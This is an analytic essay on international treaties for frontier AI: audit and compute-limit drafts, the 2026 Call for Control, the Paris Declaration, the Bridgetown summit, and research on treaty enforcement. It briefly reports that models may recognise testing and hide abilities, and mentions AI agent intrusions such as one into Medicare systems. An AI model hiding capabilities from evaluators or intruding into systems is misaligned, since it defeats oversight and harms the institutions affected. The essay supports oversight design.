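Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and how the developer manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the danger of human extinction, but their treaty would let development continue as long as the audits were satisfactory.

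Auditors would have to measure a model's dangerous abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons, or copying itself to other computers. Current tests do this poorly. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

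Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade sceptical officials, such as a randomised trial in which some non-experts attempt the work with a model's help and others without it. A failed test is now weaker evidence of safety, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and may hide an ability.

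Suppose 10 of 100 models above the threshold are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Under a pause rule, the network would pause 17 models, 9 of them unnecessarily, and let 2 dangerous models go ahead.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluation is immature, which is one reason they want several kinds of audit. Good protection against theft, for example, is useful even when a test has missed something. They also expect the rules to change as research improves. An unnecessary pause would delay a project by months, which may be acceptable if the danger is a global catastrophe, but developers would press for tests with fewer false alarms. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Since nobody can yet do that convincingly for the most capable models, their rule would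 stop many projects at the start.

A pause also applies only to developers in member states. If an outside rival is six months behind and keeps working at the same pace, a one-year pause would put it six months ahead. The treaty would therefore need to have the leading countries, including China, as members from the start, or give them strong incentives to join.

### Fixed limits and bans

Miotti and Wasil would ban all training above a fixed amount of computation and hold a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. In a separate paper, they propose a single exception, an international laboratory that could develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

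The *Tentative Draft* is more detailed. It defines artificial superintelligence, which it aims to prevent, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A new agency would apply these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
- A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and give the agency the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may start, but the agency can still order a pause.
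- Runs below 10²² need no approval.

Two-thirds of the agency's council could allow exceptions, for instance for medicine or self-driving vehicles.

The agency would verify this by keeping track of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s would need about five years to reach the main limit, but only 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and six months to reach the limit on further training, so small hidden clusters could break the lower limits fairly easily. Many small clusters working together over the internet could also reach the main limit. The treaty would treat them as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them.

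The *Tentative Draft* also provides for updating the limits. The agency's director could change them immediately if delay posed a security risk, and a majority of the 15-member council would have to approve the change within 30 days. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would have permanent seats but no veto. This procedure would be much faster than amending an ordinary treaty, but it would require five powers that guard their vetoes in the Security Council to accept majority decisions about an industry they regard as strategic.

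Non-members would face harsher treatment than under any other design. Only parties could own chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and each party would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop other countries from developing it. The annotations compare the danger from a single superintelligence in a non-member state to that of a mass nuclear exchange.

Such a ban could provoke the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent, if members attacked a data centre in a nuclear-armed state that had refused to join. It would also require large sacrifices. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the main limit is far below what leading developers were using years ago. Companies would have to give up their next models, and society would lose whatever good those models might have done.

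Supporters reply that these drawbacks are small compared with the death of everyone on Earth, which they consider the likely result of going ahead. The draft also provides a procedure for settling disputes before members take protective action. If supporters are right about the danger, their reply is strong. But experts disagree widely about the probability, and a government that puts it at 1% has to weigh that risk against the chance of war and the loss of new medicines. Its decision then depends on how likely the treaty is to work, which is also unknown.

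### The Call for Control

Governments have so far asked for less than any of these drafts would require. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That day, the Finnish president's website listed 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 20 November there were 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

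The Call proposes that companies develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. It proposes that governments coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that members of the United Nations "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

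Calling a test "mandatory" in a request to companies has little force, since only a government can make it compulsory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison does not specify whether the institution would follow the IAEA's compulsory inspections or its voluntary safety reviews.

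Most of the signatories buy frontier AI rather than build it, so they bear its risks without regulating its main developers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders and that effective safeguards therefore require international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

Civil-rights campaigners thought the Call did not go far enough. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, quotes a news agency interview with Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch. He said a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. This would be quicker than a global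 agreement for companies within reach of American and European courts, but it would not affect developers elsewhere. It also depends on an American government that has shown little wish to restrain its AI industry.

Five days later, Singapore went further than the Call. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for companies. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise called for a common legal framework, but neither leader presented a draft.

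### Washington and Beijing

The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council during its discussion of AI on 23 September. The Council could in theory impose rules on every state without waiting for ratifications, as it did in Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

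The US government opposes international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later President Trump vowed in a speech never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration fears that international rules would slow American companies while China caught up.

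China says it wants global AI governance with the United Nations at the centre. In a 2023 initiative, it claimed an equal right for every country to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China would therefore probably resist any treaty enforced by withholding chips, unless it had an equal say in when to withhold them. According to Garekar, Balakrishnan said China is determined not to miss the AI revolution because it missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of humiliation.

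Despite these differences, the two governments have begun to talk. On 20 September, before Trump received President Xi Jinping, senior officials pledged further discussions on AI safety. Axios reported that the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune.

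An incident channel between two governments, like the nuclear convention on early notification, sets no safety standard, but it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. Defection is also easier to punish between two states than in a large conference, as with pollution in the Great Lakes. If the two states agreed on a minimum standard, it would cover most of the world's frontier developers, but other countries would then live under rules they had no part in writing.

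### What the Paris signatories promised

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Two weeks later, Macron gave the totals as 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

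The first list did not include Google, Meta, xAI, any Chinese developer, or the governments of the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made promises to foreign governments that the US government did not make.

The Declaration is a diplomatic statement, not a treaty, so it is not binding under international law. But some parts of it commit the signatories to much more than other parts do.

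| Commitment | Firmest promises | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format | The shared public collection "could" include test methods and results |
| Responsibility and accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose known risks and build in ways to shut models down | Outside evaluation "where appropriate"; governments "recognize the need" to clarify liability across borders |
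| Information sharing and early warning | Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |

The promise to shut models down is the most useful, because it covers training and internal use, which most national laws barely address. An outside evaluator could test whether the shutdown mechanism works if the company allowed it. But the developers agreed to outside evaluation only in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now admits no evaluators could argue that it may keep refusing them.

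The promise to comply with national standards requires different things in different countries. In a state with no frontier AI law, there may be no standard to comply with. The signatories also acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public, but they do not promise any particular remedy.

The Declaration's wording is least definite on incident reporting, although the recent agent intrusions were a main reason for the new interest in AI safety. The signatories set no deadline for reporting, did not agree on what counts as an incident, and did not promise to warn an affected government. The Declaration would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion any sooner.

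A voluntary promise may still have some effect under domestic law. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised a shutdown mechanism it did not have could face legal action. Governments can also copy the promises into law or into their purchasing contracts. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Macron wants to make acceptance of the principles a condition of access to markets. France could not impose this alone on foreign suppliers, because it shares a single market with the rest of the EU. It would also need a more precise text, because it would be hard for a regulator to exclude a company for failing to "recognize the value" of something.

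Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway followed up with a statement of intent covering AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. In an interview for Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before and 3 in 2017.

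At the close of the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone.

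Gill had said beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and that it is not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also rejected a single model for every country. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he asked for comparable assessments and common terms so that governments could understand one another's results. He also warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards. A framework that imposes no duties can help countries that want to improve but lack the means, though it gives countries that profit from lax standards no reason to change.

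For many developing countries, access to AI matters as much as safety. The declaration of February's AI Impact Summit in India, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, proposed voluntary sharing of tools and computing resources, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Participants in Bridgetown suggested that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

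These countries also have practical safety reasons for asking. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a test in English may miss failures in those languages. Guterres has proposed a fund to build up countries' abilities, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named in the hosts' declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

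Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in an interview that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale. It would protect Barbados from a faulty model that its own hospitals or ministries were using, but it would not stop an agent on a foreign server from attacking the bank. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little bargaining power over a large developer, though a group of Caribbean states buying together would have more.

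Companies argue for both safety and faster adoption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread more quickly in the Global South. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI had called for slower development. Competing companies have some reason to prefer a common rule, since none of them wants to slow down alone. They also benefit from selling to more countries, with or without such a rule.

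The Call, the Paris Declaration and the Bridgetown appeal all leave governments to choose a threshold, name an authority that can enter a laboratory, and decide what happens to a country that refuses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get member states to start this work.

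## How the treaty designs compare

Most of the AI proposals copy parts of older safety regimes. The table compares six of those regimes. It leaves out the general drafts on emerging technologies, which governments have never negotiated, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force.

| | Health Regulations | DNA screening | Nuclear safety | Aviation | Shipping | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
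| Common standard | Core capacities; reporting within 24 hours | Checks on orders and customers | General aims; a separate regulator | Minimum rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic control | Minimum rules for ships and crews | Limits on production and consumption |
| Binding force | Binds WHO members that do not opt out | Voluntary, apart from some national rules | Binding but vague | Binding, but states may declare differences | Binding on parties | Binding on parties |
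| Updating | Assembly vote; states can opt out | Industry, standards bodies and national agencies revise the rules | Each state must ratify | Council vote, unless most members disapprove | Tacit acceptance | Two-thirds vote binds everyone; new chemicals need ratification |
| Who checks | The state scores itself; outside visits are optional | Mostly the supplier; US testers under the new policy | Other governments, from the state's own report | ICAO auditors; US and EU authorities | Port inspectors | The state reports its figures; scientists measure the air |
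| After a breach | No penalty | Loss of federally funded US customers from 2027 | Questions at a meeting | Public warning; limits on foreign routes | Detention or port ban | Extra time and help; trade limits |
| Help for poorer states | Advice, but no guaranteed money | Free software | Expert visits on request | Technical help | Technical advice | Multilateral Fund |
| Outsiders | No measures | US buying rule will exclude uncertified suppliers | No measures | Other states can refuse their aircraft | Same inspections in port | Trade restrictions |
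| Observed result | Nearly universal membership; many missed deadlines | Most providers have no known screening | Wide membership; effect on safety unknown | Laws improved more than enforcement | Rules change quickly; some tankers avoid inspection | 99.5% phase-out |

The aviation, shipping and ozone treaties combine outside evidence of a breach with consequences for the offender. The Health Regulations and the nuclear convention rely mainly on what governments report about themselves, and neither penalizes a breach.

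The penalties may not explain the difference in results. An official can stop an aircraft, a ship or a barrel of CFCs at the border, but not a foreign power station or a badly run disease laboratory. So the type of hazard partly determines which treaty designs are possible. The ozone negotiators also had good substitutes for most CFCs. Six well-known cases are too few to separate these influences.

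### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines the quantitative research on treaties between three or more countries. Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

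These studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade flows and child labour. To compare the results, the researchers converted each one into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value near zero means the estimated effect is indistinguishable from chance.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the pooled studies showed no measurable effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, names the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

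Poirier and Hoffman found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies was the only design choice that seemed to improve results. They found no link between results and complaint procedures, oversight or transparency. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better than those from large ones. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, the nuclear convention's peer reviews achieve little, and much of what governments now propose for AI would also achieve little.

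However, a z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. An effect of 2% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points has a z of 4, while an effect of 20% with a standard error of 10 points has a z of only 2. Trade researchers can compare thousands of pairs of countries over many years, so they may detect small effects that researchers in other fields would miss.

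Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a treaty may also appear to have no effect because research is lacking. This matters especially for treaties meant to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for researchers to tell quickly whether a rule has worked.

The link with enforcement is only a correlation. States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and small forums may do well because their members agree from the start. Enforcement is also a broad category. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists legal penalties, fines, and "naming and shaming" as forms of it. A red flag on ICAO's website and an order to pay a fine would both count, so negotiators cannot use the result to choose between them.

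Other research is more favorable to oversight. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) reports recent findings that human-rights practices improve when states report to monitoring bodies. Both results could be true if reporting helps in some countries and under some treaties but makes little difference on average.

### High compliance with easy duties

Many scholars used to judge treaties by whether states complied, and by that measure the record looked good. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes blamed most breaches on ambiguous treaties, limited government capacity, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. They thought punishment was usually too costly and too political. Noémie Laurens of the Geneva Graduate Institute likewise writes that many developing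 countries cannot afford to carry out their duties under environmental treaties, a problem that penalties do not solve.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may show only that states choose treaties they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, which would not show that rehearsals are useless.

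A treaty is deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would have cut its pollution from 100 units to 80 anyway. If a treaty sets a limit of 85, the country complies, but the treaty has no effect. If the limit is 40 and the country gets down to 55, it breaks the treaty but pollutes 25 units less than it would have without it.

By this measure, the nuclear convention looks less impressive than its compliance record suggests, because nearly any government can claim to have taken "appropriate steps". The Health Regulations look somewhat better than their compliance record suggests. They required laboratories and trained staff that many countries did not have, so a country could improve a great deal and still miss the deadline.

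Downs and colleagues use a model of two states that each begin with a tariff of 100% to explain why deeper treaties need more enforcement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. The other state can punish a cheat by abandoning the deal for T periods. Let g be the cheat's gain in one period and l its loss in each period of punishment. Let δ be today's value of one unit received a period later. Cheating does not pay if

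g ≤ l × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the value that Downs and colleagues use, two periods of punishment deter cheating if the one-period gain from cheating (g) is no more than about 1.85 times the loss from each period of punishment (l). Permanent punishment deters it if g is no more than 19 times l. In their example, sustaining a 5% tariff cut takes two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. This assumes that the other state notices the cheating after one period. If detection takes longer, the cheating state gains more before the punishment starts.

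Oil tankers provide the best real example of how the designs compare. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Scholars who play down enforcement had credited transparency, whereas Downs and colleagues stress the detentions. Both seem to have mattered, because inspectors can easily check a tank and a detained ship loses money.

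Nuclear arms control fits the argument less well. The treaties signed around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, and one reduced the warheads it covered by 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons no longer existed. But the treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The theory also becomes hard to test if critics can reclassify every unenforced success as shallow.

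Downs and colleagues called the Montreal Protocol shallow too, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before ratification. This was a reasonable judgement in 1996, but China and India had not yet had to make their cuts. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

If one country breaks its tariff promises under a trade treaty, another can raise its own tariffs in return. But no sensible government would respond to lax safety at a virus laboratory abroad by relaxing safety at its own, so a safety treaty needs a penalty from a different field, such as the loss of landing rights.

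Even in trade, enforcement depends on the consent of powerful members. Before 1995, either party to a trade dispute could block a ruling. Under the World Trade Organization's stricter system, a panel's ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it or the loser appeals. But the United States refused to approve new appeal judges, so from December 2019 the appeals body could no longer decide cases.

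### Strict duties or many members

Downs and colleagues suggest that some regimes might achieve more by admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules. Those members could then set stricter duties and enforce them. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether states must choose between a strict treaty and a large one.

Strict duties can put off even governments that usually favour cooperation. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) argues that democratic leaders may avoid environmental treaties with stricter legal duties because failing to comply would hurt them politically at home.

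Suppose ten countries run equally risky laboratories. A strict treaty would cut each member's risk by 80%, but only four countries would join. A weak treaty would cut it by 30%, and all ten would join. The total risk falls by 32% with the strict treaty and by 30% with the weak one, so there is little to choose between them. That changes if the risk is uneven:

| Who joins the strict treaty | Cut in total risk, strict treaty | Cut in total risk, weak treaty |
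|---|---|---|
| Four of ten equally risky countries | 32% | 30% |
| Four average countries, while a country with half of the total risk stays out | 18% | 30% |
| Four countries with 90% of the total risk | 72% | 30% |

Which countries join a treaty matters more than how many do. A strict treaty with few members is therefore more promising for frontier AI, where a few countries host the leading developers, than for pandemics, which could start almost anywhere.

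Governments may also hold back because they fear being the only ones to act. A minimum-participation clause addresses this by keeping a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. Diallo notes in a paper on the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty that some treaties need a certain percentage of states to ratify, while others need ratifications from a particular geographic or economic group.

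Suppose each of five states can adopt a safety regime that costs it 3 units and gives every state, including itself, 1 unit of benefit. A state that acts alone loses 2 units. If the treaty takes effect only when all five have ratified, each state gets 5 − 3 = 2 units if they all ratify and nothing if any of them refuses, so each has reason to ratify. If four ratifications are enough, the fifth state gets 4 units by staying out and 2 by joining. Under the lower threshold, the four members still know they will not be acting alone, but one state can free-ride.

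A treaty that takes effect only after every required state joins prevents those states from free riding, but it also lets any one of them block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it is still not in force after three decades.

A treaty's threshold for taking effect can also measure activity. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states that accounted for a set share of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Pandemic Agreement only counts states, so it could take effect without the main vaccine-producing countries.

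### One AI duty in three forms

These choices are easier to judge when applied to a single duty, such as a rule that nobody may use or release a frontier AI model above an agreed capability without independent evaluation. According to *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023), developers will adopt such measures more readily if they expect their competitors to comply, which is a reason to make the measures uniform.

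The table shows three ways to write this duty. All three are illustrations, not government proposals, and their dates and voting rules are invented. In each version, "use" includes use inside the developer's own company, except for the evaluation itself. Computing power is only a first filter, so developers must run a short preliminary test on every model trained with more than an agreed amount.

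| | Reviewed duty (nuclear model) | Audited minimum (aviation model) | Adjustable schedule (ozone model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | States take appropriate steps to have models evaluated before use | States ban use without a certificate from a licensed evaluator | States ban unevaluated use above a capability level, which becomes stricter on fixed dates |
| Trigger | The national regulator judges that a model could cause a catastrophe | The model reaches a set score on common tests, for example of hacking | The highest level from 2028 and the next from 2030; poorer states get three more years |
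| Updating | Meetings issue guidance; amendments need ratification | A technical council changes the tests, and the change applies after six months unless most states object | A two-thirds vote, with a majority of the states that host frontier developers, binds everyone after six months |
| Check | Annual national reports and questions from other states | International auditors examine the regulator and repeat some evaluations | National reports and inspections of large data centres |
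| After a breach | More questions | Other states stop accepting the country's certificates | Help first, then loss of access to AI chips |
| Help for poorer states | Advice on request | Training for regulators | A fund pays for evaluators |
| Outsiders | No measures | Their models need a member's certificate to enter member markets | Members sell them no AI chips and buy no AI services from them unless they meet the rules |

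States could agree on the reviewed duty most easily, since many would hardly have to change their laws. Its most likely failure is a report that is honest but incomplete. If a company used an unevaluated model internally for six months and told nobody, its government would not know to report it, and foreign officials would not know what to ask. Japan's peer reviewers missed TEPCO's tsunami estimate in the same way. A major power might well join because the duty requires so little, but its membership would then be weak evidence that its developers were careful. If it stayed out, the members could do little more than invite it to their meetings.

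The audited minimum would cover public releases better, because developers would need certificates to sell abroad. But this requirement does not directly apply to models they never sell. Members could close part of this gap by withdrawing the certificates for all of a developer's products if it used an unevaluated model internally. Suppose such use is worth $2 billion to a company, and losing its certificates would cost it $10 billion. If the company cares only about money, the rule deters it once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Auditors could raise that chance by comparing computing records with the list of evaluated models and by protecting whistleblowers. A company that sells only at home would lose little even if caught.

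Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so regulators should choose the evaluator. If a major power stayed out of the treaty, members would have to either give up its uncertified models or exempt it, and an exemption would lead other countries to ask for the same treatment.

The adjustable schedule would suit a changing technology better, because members could lower the capability level or bring a date forward without ratifying the treaty again. The fund would also help countries that have no evaluators of their own. However, a state that lost an important vote could leave.

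Secret use of a model inside a company would be harder to detect than the illegal CFC-11 was, because a model running on the company's own servers may leave no trace outside. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they could not tell from its electricity use whether the model inside had passed an evaluation. The history of oil tankers suggests regulating something that inspectors can see. For example, the treaty could require chips in large data centres to keep records that operators cannot alter. Engineers would first have to show that such records are reliable, and companies would want assurance that inspectors could not use them to steal trade secrets.

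The threat to withhold chips works only if the countries that control the supply take part. Llerena notes that most makers of high-quality AI chips are in the United States or allied countries, and that one Taiwanese company dominates advanced manufacturing. Without the United States, the members would lose much of their leverage. If China stayed out, the restrictions would slow its developers but also give it more reason to make its own chips.

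A minimum-participation clause could keep the treaty from taking effect until countries with a set share of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI have joined. Suppose the United States hosts 60% of that capacity, China 20%, and all other countries the remaining 20%. With a threshold of 85%, either the United States or China could block the treaty by staying out. A threshold of 75% would let the treaty start without China, but the American government might then refuse to impose rules on its companies that their Chinese rivals could ignore.
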